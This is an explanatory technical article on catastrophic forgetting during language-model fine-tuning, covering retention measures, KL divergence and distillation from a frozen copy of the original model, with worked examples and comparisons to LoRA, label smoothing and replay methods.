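# Distillation from a model's own earlier predictions as a guard against forgetting in fine-tuning, compared with LoRA and other methods

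## Fine-tuning, forgetting and how both are measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a working language model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a new purpose, such as answering legal questions, using a company's software tools, or handling a language the model is bad at. It usually achieves that purpose, but it also tends to damage abilities that the new examples don't cover. Some methods limit the damage by restricting which weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) may change, or how far. Others mix old training data back in. Distillation from the model's own earlier predictions works on the model's outputs instead. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and adds a second training target, staying close to the probabilities that the copy assigns to each next word.

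Training a new model from scratch would avoid forgetting, but pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is prohibitively expensive. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), this is why developers adapt finished models. The paper adds that forgetting can harm reasoning, robustness and safe behaviour as well as test scores.

### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

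A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but these four are enough to show the arithmetic.

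The network does not produce these probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each token a raw score z, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 give the four probabilities above. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change them.

Training usually measures how wrong a prediction was with cross-entropy. For an ordinary label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient pushes each logit in proportion to the label (1 for the correct token, 0 for the rest) minus the token's current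 probability. With "all" as the label, this difference is +0.56 for "all", −0.33 for "the", −0.15 for "your" and −0.08 for "that". A single label therefore pushes down the logits of all the other tokens, including those that would also be good English.

In pretraining this does little harm. *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model learns the distribution over continuations if it sees the same context often enough with different ones. A fine-tuning set may well contain only one answer per prompt, in which case nothing in it supports the alternatives.

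Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this loss to example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it as

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the example's earlier answer tokens, even if it would have written different ones.

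### KL divergence

Cross-entropy against a label looks at one token's probability. To compare two whole distributions P and Q, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, that P comes from the original model (the model as it was before fine-tuning) and that Q comes from the fine-tuned one:

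| Token | P (original) | Q (fine-tuned) | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.243 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.361 |
| your | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.230 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.348 |

Both models rank the tokens in the same order and would most often write "all", but the divergence is still 0.35 because the probabilities of the other tokens have fallen so much. Swapping P and Q gives 0.23, so an author has to state the order (the two orders are called forward and reverse KL). Cross-entropy with P as the target equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P. Training Q does not change the entropy of P, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers KL(P‖Q) by the same amount.

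### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, in a small neural network that learned sums. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the experiment. The network first mastered the 17 "ones" facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Then it trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials and to 1% after ten, and by the fifteenth it got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's abrupt forgetting "catastrophic interference", though it is now more commonly called "catastrophic forgetting".

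French attributes the forgetting to the single set of weights that all the facts share, which also allows the network to generalise. New training changes those weights, and the new loss has no term for the old facts. Freezing all the weights would preserve the old facts but prevent the network from learning new ones. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe this as a constraint on both brains and artificial networks, which must be plastic enough to learn new information and stable enough to keep the old.

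Forgetting here means any drop, after fine-tuning, in abilities that the training data did not target, and retention is the degree to which those abilities survive. How much current language models forget depends heavily on the training. *MIXSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, reports one of the harsher cases. SFT on invented facts gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, perfect recall of them, but its average score on five unrelated benchmarks fell from 82.6% to 43.2%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training in almost 30 combinations of model and training, chosen to reflect common practice. It found mostly low to moderate forgetting, so "catastrophic" is often too strong a word.

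### Three measures of retention

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to compare a model's accuracy on held-out benchmarks, which are sets of test questions not used in training, before and after fine-tuning. The result depends on the choice of benchmark. In the *MIXSD* run just mentioned, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 33.2% on competition mathematics but only from 86.0% to 84.8% on a programming test, so testing programming alone would have shown almost no forgetting.

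There is also no obvious rule for choosing tests that reliably stand in for forgetting overall. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss was on tests where the model must write code, mathematics or refusals, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers general knowledge, held fairly steady. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's MMLU score dropped by 19.6 points when the model was taught facts about fictitious authors.

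Standard tests don't detect some of the changes caused by fine-tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter model on legal data. Its scores on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test rose by less than 1%, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. They distinguish between what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows a required format or procedure. Whether a change in default behaviour, such as longer answers or more refusals, is a loss depends on the application.

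Averages also conceal movement within a single test. If a model forgets 10 answers in 100 and gains 10 others, its accuracy has not changed. Harmon and colleagues therefore count individual questions that flip from right to wrong, and separately those that flip the other way. On multiple-choice tests some flips are merely lucky guesses that later ran out of luck, so they subtract an estimate of these:

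chance flips = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%. If 10% of the questions flipped to wrong, 8% remain as forgetting beyond chance. (Their own illustration has "about 6%" for this case, which does not follow from the formula.) The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options.

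Forgetting can also be measured by perplexity on general text, which requires no questions or answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, so an average loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Prashant and colleagues define forgetting as the rise in average loss on text from the old tasks. This measure registers small shifts that leave every benchmark answer unchanged. But it averages over all tokens, most of which matter little, so it can hide large changes in the few that matter. If the loss on one decisive token in a thousand, such as the first word of a refusal, rises from 0.1 to 5, the average loss rises by about 0.005 and perplexity by about half a per cent. Developers also rarely release their pretraining data, so testers usually have to find substitute text.

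The third measure is the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, averaged over some body of text. It needs no correct answers and compares the models' whole output distributions. But it counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so a fine-tuned model that has come to prefer "large" to "big", or has corrected an old mistake, scores worse than one that has done neither. A small average can also hide a large shift on the few prompts that matter, or on a kind of text that the tester left out. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) starts from the possibility that output KL does not fully predict forgetting, and measures damage to the model's internal circuits instead. Raw distance between old and new weights seems a poor substitute, because Joshi and colleagues tracked it in several forms and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot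 catastrophically and those that did not.

### Lost, or only out of reach

A wrong answer on a benchmark does not show that a model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that, when asked who was president of the United States, might answer and then continue into code. The code often contained further answers, which made it hard for a grader to extract the real one. The models' ability to follow the format had suffered more than their knowledge, and showing them a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

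Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this more cleanly in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and when they repeated the procedure at the end of fine-tuning, it returned to 96%. The two halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. It restored the habit of answering that kind of question. Multimodal models have also partly regained skills that they appeared to have lost.

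Measured forgetting also depends on when the model is tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented facts, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered during the same fine-tuning even though none of its facts reappeared, and then slowly declined. A single test at the lowest point would have shown an almost total loss.

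These experiments used isolated facts, which are easier to hide and recover cleanly than, say, skill at long proofs. French mentions a relearning test from the earlier literature, which measures how quickly a network regains what it lost, and notes that later work found plenty of forgetting that was not shallow. Whether an ability is hidden or gone may not matter to someone using the model, who can't get the answer either way. It matters a good deal to whoever has to repair the model, because a hidden ability may return after a few minutes of training.

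### The retention–learning frontier

These measures mean little without the accuracy on the target task, which is the task fine-tuning is supposed to teach. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is zero, the model forgets nothing but also learns nothing. Prashant and colleagues got a result close to this on Qwen3-4B with a method that skips the tokens a model finds hardest. The average of four general benchmarks ended slightly above where it started, but target-task accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%.

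The remedy is to plot both numbers, target-task accuracy on one axis and retention on the other. Each training run is a point. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moves the point, and the runs that no other run of the same method beats on both axes form that method's retention–learning frontier. The following numbers are invented, with retention as the percentage of the original benchmark score that survives:

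| Run (invented numbers) | Target-task accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, large learning rate | 85 | 80 |
| Method A, medium learning rate | 80 | 92 |
| Method A, small learning rate | 72 | 97 |
| Method B | 80 | 92 |
| Method C | 85 | 93 |

A paper that introduced method B and compared it with A at the large learning rate would correctly report 12 points more retention. This would not show that B is better than A, because A reaches the same accuracy and retention with a smaller learning rate, which puts B on A's curve. Method C is on a better curve. It keeps 93% at an accuracy where A keeps 80%, and none of A's settings in this example matches that.

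This is why a fair comparison holds target-task accuracy equal and compares retention, or fixes a tolerable amount of forgetting and compares how much each method learns within it. Many published comparisons instead tune each method for the highest target-task score, which can select the plain SFT setting that forgets the most. When Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, a gentler SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, equivalent to one question in a 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more on the old ones.

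Lowering the learning rate sometimes reduces forgetting only at the expense of much lower accuracy on the new task. In the fictitious-authors experiment by Prashant and colleagues, SFT at the usual rate reached 83.5% on the new facts, but its scores on the general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points. At a small rate, they fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached just 65.8%. Their own method, which shrinks the step whenever the loss is high, reached 83.3% with no average drop on the benchmarks. This is a strong result because the method nearly matched the accuracy of SFT at the usual rate. However, they chose their checkpoints by target-task score, so an SFT run stopped at 81% or 82% might have forgotten much less.

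Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a method that trains the model on its own sampled answers, allowing each up to three points of forgetting. The two methods gained almost the same on chemistry questions (35.6 and 36.0 points), and both gained 28.5 points on tool use. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 7.3 points and the other method gained 18.5.

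## The model's own earlier predictions as training targets

The anchor is the frozen model whose predictions serve as the second training target, and distillation from the anchor means training towards those predictions. The technique is about a decade old and comes from image recognition, where researchers applied an idea for compressing networks to the problem of extending them.

### From compressing a network to preserving one

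Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to replace a large network, or an ensemble of networks, with a small one that needed less computation to run. A trained classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and they argued that these small probabilities hold much of what it has learned. For example, a classifier shown a BMW is very unlikely to call it a garbage truck, but much more likely to do that than to call it a carrot. An ordinary label omits this information because it puts all the probability on one answer. They therefore trained the small network on soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gives to each answer.

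On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A small network trained on labels alone made 146, and one that also matched the soft targets made 74. In another experiment, which bears more directly on forgetting, the small network's training images included no 3s, but it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Correcting its overall bias against answering "3" raised this to 98.6%. The network had learned about threes from the large network's probabilities on other digits. A guard against forgetting must likewise protect abilities that the new training data seldom cover.

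Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used soft targets to preserve what a network had already learned. They wanted to add new categories to an image classifier whose original training images were no longer available. They ran the original network on each new image and recorded its probabilities for the old categories, even if the image fitted none of them. Then they added an output layer for the new categories and trained it alone as a warm-up. Finally, they trained the whole network to predict the new labels while still reproducing the recorded probabilities for the old categories.

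The main experiments used AlexNet, an early image network, trained either on ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) or on Places365 (365 kinds of scene). The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the seven pairings. Joint training mixes the old images back in, so its accuracy is roughly what can be achieved with the old data.

| Old task, then new task | Old task before | Old task after fine-tuning | Old task after Learning without Forgetting | Old task after joint training | New task: fine-tuning / Learning without Forgetting |
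|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then bird species | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 57.0 / 57.7 |
| Places365, then bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 35.8 / 34.8 |
| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 99.3 / 99.3 |

The recorded predictions prevented more than half of the forgetting in the first two rows but little more than a quarter in the third. Unlike handwritten digits, photographs of birds still draw on most of what an object classifier has learned. The method also gave less protection in VGG, a larger network. After VGG was trained on bird species, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 60.6%, compared with 68.6% after joint training and 50.7% after plain fine-tuning.

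Li and Hoiem also tested plain fine-tuning with a tenth of the learning rate on the shared weights. On birds, it scored 52.2% on the old task and 54.9% on the new one, worse than their method on both. The warm-up mattered a great deal for the baseline. Without it, fine-tuning fell to 42.5% on ImageNet, while their method still scored 53.5%. A comparison that skipped the warm-up would have made the method's advantage look about three times as large as it does in the table.

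Another group independently developed a nearly identical method, called A-LTM, but concluded, unlike Li and Hoiem, that old data are necessary. That group started with small datasets and moved to large ones, and saw much larger losses in performance on the old tasks. Li and Hoiem attribute most of the disagreement to this choice of datasets. Their own networks were already well trained and received only five or six thousand new images, which is closer to how people fine-tune language models.

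### The loss and its gradient

In an image classifier with separate output layers, the old and new targets compete only for the shared weights. A language model has one vocabulary and one set of logits, so the label and the anchor's prediction can demand different probabilities for the same token. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a paper that Hoiem also co-wrote, give the loss in its usual form for this case:

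L = L_task + λ · T² · KL(p‖q)

L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labels, p is the anchor's next-token distribution, and q is the fine-tuned model's. The KL term is an average over the tokens of the training text, λ is its weight in the loss, and T is the temperature.

The temperature, T, comes from Hinton and colleagues. Both models divide their logits by T before the softmax, for this term only. A T above 1 flattens the distributions, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12 at T = 2, the value that Li and Hoiem used. At T = 0.5, which Kaplan and colleagues used, they become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight in training. Hinton and colleagues set T to 20 for the digits because their large network was so confident that the useful differences lay between very small probabilities,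 such as one in a million and one in a billion.

To find the gradient, note that KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, and that only the second sum depends on the fine-tuned model. Its logits z enter through

ln qᵢ = zᵢ/T − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zᵢ is qᵢ/T. Because the anchor's probabilities sum to 1, everything else collapses to

∂KL/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

The gradient on each logit is simply the fine-tuned model's probability minus the anchor's, divided by the temperature.

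The factor T² offsets the shrinking of the gradient at high temperatures. As the temperature rises, all the probabilities move close to 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, and the difference qᵢ − pᵢ itself shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The whole gradient then shrinks as 1/T², so without the factor the term would be about 400 times weaker at T = 20. With it, a given λ gives the term roughly the same weight when an engineer changes the temperature.

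At T = 1 the full gradient on a logit is

(qᵢ − yᵢ) + λ(qᵢ − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other token. If the anchor is the model from which training starts, q equals p at the first step and the second part is exactly zero. The first step is therefore the same as in plain SFT. The anchor's pull appears only once the model has moved, and it grows as the model moves further, much as a spring resists stretching. One consequence is that the term offers no protection against a single very large first step.

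### A worked example

Suppose the original model gives tokens A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 in some context, and the label is D. The first step raises D's logit in proportion to 0.95 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. A's logit falls faster than B's, so plain SFT changes the odds between the alternatives as well as lowering all their logits. With a step size of 1, the odds of A against B would drop from 1.67 to 1.36.

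With the anchor term present, training in this one context settles where the two parts of the gradient cancel. Setting their sum to zero gives

q = (y + λp)/(1 + λ)

which is a weighted average of the label and the original prediction.

| λ | A | B | C | D (the label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 0 (plain SFT) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.914 |
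| 1 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| 2.2 | 0.344 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.273 | 0.136 | 0.136 |

For every λ above zero, the probabilities of A, B and C keep their original ratio of 10 : 6 : 3, including at λ = 1, where D has become clearly the most likely answer. The model can therefore learn an answer while preserving the rest of its distribution to some extent.

D stays ahead of A while 1 + 0.05λ is greater than 0.5λ, so λ must be below 1/(0.5 − 0.05), or about 2.2. In general, the label stays ahead if λ is below 1/(p_top − p_label), where p_top is the original model's highest probability and p_label is the probability it gave to the label. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the label always stays ahead when λ is 1 or less. But if the original gave 0.98 to another token and 0.001 to the label, the limit is only 1.02. A strong anchor therefore blocks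 corrections where the original gave another token a much higher probability than the label, but still allows them where the two probabilities were close.

A model that always writes its most probable token will write D at λ = 1, but one that samples from its probabilities will write D only 53% of the time. It would get an answer of five such tokens right in about 4% of attempts.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence changes these numbers. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) penalises KL(q‖p) instead. In the same example, this also preserves the ratio between A, B and C, but the label, D, ends at 0.40 for λ = 1 and at 0.999 for λ = 0.1, compared with 0.53 and 0.91 above. A value of λ taken from one paper may therefore be much too strong or too weak in another.

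In practice, a model can't adjust its logits separately for each context, because all contexts share the same weights. An update that suits one context shifts the predictions in thousands of others. Probably no setting of the weights reaches the weighted average in every context, and training usually stops well before the two gradients balance. The threshold explains which labels a strong anchor will resist, but the right λ has to be found by experiment.

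### Two methods that look similar

Label smoothing also trains on soft targets, but it consults no model. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) defines it as moving a small share ε of the probability from the label to all K classes equally:

target = (1 − ε) · label + ε/K

The paper shows that label smoothing is equivalent to adding a second cross-entropy term with relative weight ε/(1 − ε), whose target is the uniform distribution. Label smoothing is thus distillation from an "anchor" that gives every token the same probability. In the worked example, a weight of 1 would give D 0.625 and each of the others 0.125, so the ratio 10 : 6 : 3 would become 1 : 1 : 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, a good synonym and a fragment of another language both get a target probability of one in a million. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident,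 but its uniform target contains no information about the model's earlier predictions.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) demonstrated the loss of information from label smoothing on handwritten digits. A large network trained with smoothing made slightly fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but a small network distilled from it made more errors than one distilled from the unsmoothed network (0.91% against 0.74%). Smoothing had pushed the large network towards assigning the same probabilities to the wrong digits for every example of a given digit, which erased the differences between examples that make soft targets useful for distillation.

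Müller and colleagues correctly describe both label smoothing and distillation as fitting soft targets, so the term can be confusing. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024), for example, calls its best method against forgetting "Soft Targets." When a paper on forgetting uses the term, readers have to check where the probabilities come from before concluding that the model's earlier predictions reduced forgetting.

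Distillation from a stronger teacher uses the same KL term to change the student rather than to preserve what it already does. For example, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, pruned a 32-billion-parameter model to as little as 16% of its size and trained the smaller model to match the full model's probabilities. The goal there is a perfect match, and the gradient starts large and shrinks as the student improves. When the targets are the model's own earlier predictions, the KL gradient starts at zero because the model already matches them, and a perfect match after fine-tuning would mean that the model had learned nothing.

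The two can even use the same formula. Li, Yang and colleagues (*Logits-Based Finetuning*, 2025) add the label to a teacher's probabilities and rescale the result to sum to 1, as in the λ = 1 row of the table. They too chose this target because it keeps the label most probable and preserves the odds among the alternatives. But their teacher has 70 billion parameters and their students are much smaller, so the teacher's probabilities add new knowledge of mathematics rather than preserve the student's existing knowledge.

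The anchor method is commonly called "self-distillation", but that term is even broader. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An et al., 2026) uses it for any case where the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. In that paper's method, the teacher's prompt includes the correct answer, so the teacher is also a source of new knowledge.

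### Choosing the anchor

When the KL term anchors the model to its original predictions, it discourages forgetting, but it also discourages correcting mistakes and making harmless changes that the new task requires, such as using a different answer format.

Kaplan and colleagues avoid the problem with formats by taking the snapshot later. They first fine-tune for one epoch (one pass through the data) on questions whose answers the model already knows, which teaches the model the format with little damage to its knowledge. They then freeze the result as the anchor before adding unfamiliar facts. This approach relies on the first epoch being harmless, because the later snapshot can't protect knowledge the model has already lost.

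When Li and Hoiem added several groups of categories in turn, they recorded new predictions from the current network before each group. Because the targets were replaced each time, small losses could accumulate, and after several additions their method fell behind joint training on the oldest task. Using the first model's predictions throughout would avoid this, but that model was never trained on the tasks in between, so its predictions would pull the network away from them.

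Some methods update the teacher slowly as the model trains. After every step, Zhu and colleagues set the teacher's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the current model's. The original weights then make up 37% of the teacher after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. This averaging smooths training, but it protects the original model's abilities poorly in runs longer than a few hundred steps.

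### The cost of a second prediction

The anchor has to make its own prediction for every training token, which takes a forward pass (computing the outputs) but no backward pass (computing the gradients). *PriFT* (2026) uses the usual estimate that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. An SFT step then takes as much compute as three forward passes, and the anchor adds a fourth, an increase of 33%. Riemer and colleagues count a backward pass as equal to one forward pass, so their figure is 50%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured 23.7% more training time on LLaMA-2-7B.

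Memory can be the bigger obstacle. In the same test, memory use rose from 39 to 88 GB. A frozen copy of seven billion weights takes only about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so much of the increase probably came from something else, perhaps storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Computing the loss in chunks and discarding each chunk's logits can avoid some of that. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce peak memory from 78 to 58 GB in their own setup.

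LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model because it freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. Switching off the correction restores the original model. Riemer and colleagues suggest that LoRA also removes nearly all of the extra computation, which is doubtful because a correction in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. Computing the original model's predictions therefore still requires a separate forward pass.

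If the training text is fixed, an engineer can instead run the anchor once and store its predictions, as Li and Hoiem did. They had to store at most 1,000 probabilities per image, whereas a language model produces one for every entry in its vocabulary at every token. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives the storage sizes for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The table's third column scales these sizes to a fine-tuning set of ten million tokens.

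| What is stored | Bytes per token | Ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for the whole vocabulary | 303,872 | 3.0 TB |
| The final hidden state | 8,192 | 82 GB |
| The 256 most probable tokens | 1,536 | 15 GB |

The final hidden state is the vector that the network's output layer turns into logits. Multiplying it by a saved copy of that layer rebuilds the whole distribution, so storing the hidden state loses nothing and takes a small fraction of the space that full logits need. Storing full logits is impractical at the scale of pretraining. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) puts them at 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens from Llama 3.

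Storing only the most probable tokens (top-k storage) is the popular shortcut, but it changes the loss. In the worked example, storing only A and B keeps 0.8 of the probability. Ryskulov and colleagues treat the missing probabilities as zero, which makes the gradient on each logit 0.8qᵢ − pᵢ for A and B and 0.8qᵢ for the rest. At the first step, when the model is still identical to the anchor, the gradient is −0.10 for A, −0.06 for B, +0.12 for C and +0.04 for D. Training moves against the gradient, so the term meant to preserve the distribution immediately distorts it by raising A and B and lowering the others, including the label.

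The alternative is to rescale the stored probabilities to sum to 1, which gives 0.625 and 0.375 here. The gradient is then zero at the start, as it should be. But Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the rescaled loss depends only on the odds among the stored tokens and does not limit how much probability moves to other tokens. In the example, D could rise to almost 1 without increasing the loss, as long as A and B kept their ratio. They tested this by training a small Llama model on the top 256 tokens of a larger one, with no label loss. The small model ended with 7.8% of its probability outside those tokens, compared with 2.2% for the larger model and 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Adding the label loss reduced the gap about fourfold.

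Anshumann and colleagues tested two ways to correct for keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens when training a 300-million-parameter model from a larger one. Training on labels alone gave a loss of 2.81, and full distillation gave 2.75. Distilling from only the top 12 tokens gave 2.87, worse than no distillation, and using the top 50 gave 2.80. Adding a "ghost token" to the top 50 to represent all the remaining probability lowered the loss to 2.77. Storing about 12 tokens drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities matched full distillation at 2.75, because such a sample is correct on average. As an anchor, the ghost token has an advantage over random sampling because its gradient is exactly zero at the start, rather than zero only on average.

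The damage is often small when the stored tokens hold nearly all the probability. Ryskulov and colleagues stored the top 100 tokens and got almost the same training loss as with a live teacher, while each step took about 29% less time. But all of these tests involved distilling a larger model into a smaller one, where the student starts far from its teacher and a slight bias has little noticeable effect. A fine-tuned model starts out identical to its anchor, so the same bias may be a large part of the anchor's effect. The stored share of probability is also not a reliable check. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study of tool use in which the top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability but left out tokens that were critical to the model's decision.

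## Which text the predictions are matched on

The KL term compares the fine-tuned model with the anchor only on the text that the engineer feeds to both. With that choice made explicit, the loss is

L = L_task + λ · E_{c∼R} [KL(p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c))]

where c is a context (the tokens so far), R is the body of text that supplies the contexts, and p and q are the next-token distributions of the anchor and the fine-tuned model. A context that never appears in R adds nothing to the loss, however far the model drifts there. Its only protection is indirect: all contexts share the same weights, so holding the predictions steady on R tends to steady them elsewhere too. R can be the new task's own text, stored text from earlier tasks, general text, or text that the original model writes.

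### The new task's own text

Matching predictions on the fine-tuning set itself, as in Li and Hoiem's method, requires no extra data. It directly protects the model's predictions in contexts that resemble the new task, but any protection in other contexts comes only through the shared weights. The label and the anchor also conflict most on this text, since both apply to the same tokens.

Matching predictions only on the new task's inputs can fail completely when old and new inputs differ. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, split a ten-class set of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. They trained a network on the tasks in turn, then tested it on all ten classes at once. Plain training scored 19.6%, about what a network would get if it recognised only the last two classes. Learning without Forgetting, which matches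 predictions on the new task's inputs, also scored 19.6%. But these networks started from random weights and trained for 50 epochs on each task, which is much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning.

On language models, the same choice has worked far better. Riemer and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a writing task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They compared a KL penalty on the task text with ordinary next-token training on passages from an open web collection, used as a substitute for Qwen's unpublished pretraining data. The table averages results over five tasks and four model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks, and the target gain is the rise in a text-similarity score that started at about 81.

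| Protection | Forgetting | Target gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| One web passage per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| One web passage, KL weight 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Three web passages, KL weight 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A penalty of weight 0.01, applied only to text such as headlines, removed more than nine-tenths of the forgetting on benchmarks that include programming and general knowledge. Much of the damage in such short runs is probably a general change in how the model writes, so preventing that change on one kind of text also prevents it on others. The penalty reduced the target gain by more than a quarter. Using web passages instead preserved almost all of the gain but left a third of the forgetting. Increasing the number of web passages per example from one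 to seven reduced forgetting only slightly, from 5.4 points to 4.9.

The combined runs did best at full target gain. Riemer and colleagues describe the web passages as extra examples in the fine-tuning set, so the KL term in those runs may also have covered the web text. If it did, part of the improvement comes from matching predictions on general text.

### Stored text with saved predictions

An engineer who still has the old data can apply the penalty on that data. Buzzega and colleagues call their version dark experience replay, after "dark knowledge", Hinton's name for the information in soft targets. During training, the method saves a small random sample of inputs, each with the logits the network produced at that moment. Later training penalises the squared distance between the saved logits and the current ones. This is slightly stricter than a KL penalty, because it also penalises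 a uniform shift of all the logits, which doesn't change the probabilities.

Once the store holds its maximum of M inputs, the nth input to arrive replaces a random stored one with probability M/n. Every input so far then has the same chance of being in the store, so the sample stays representative without anyone having to mark where one task ends and the next begins. However, some of the saved logits date from when the network was still poor or biased towards earlier tasks, so a second version also trains on the stored labels.

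| Accuracy on all ten classes (%) | 200 stored images | 500 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (ordinary replay) | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
| Saved logits | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| Saved logits and labels | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

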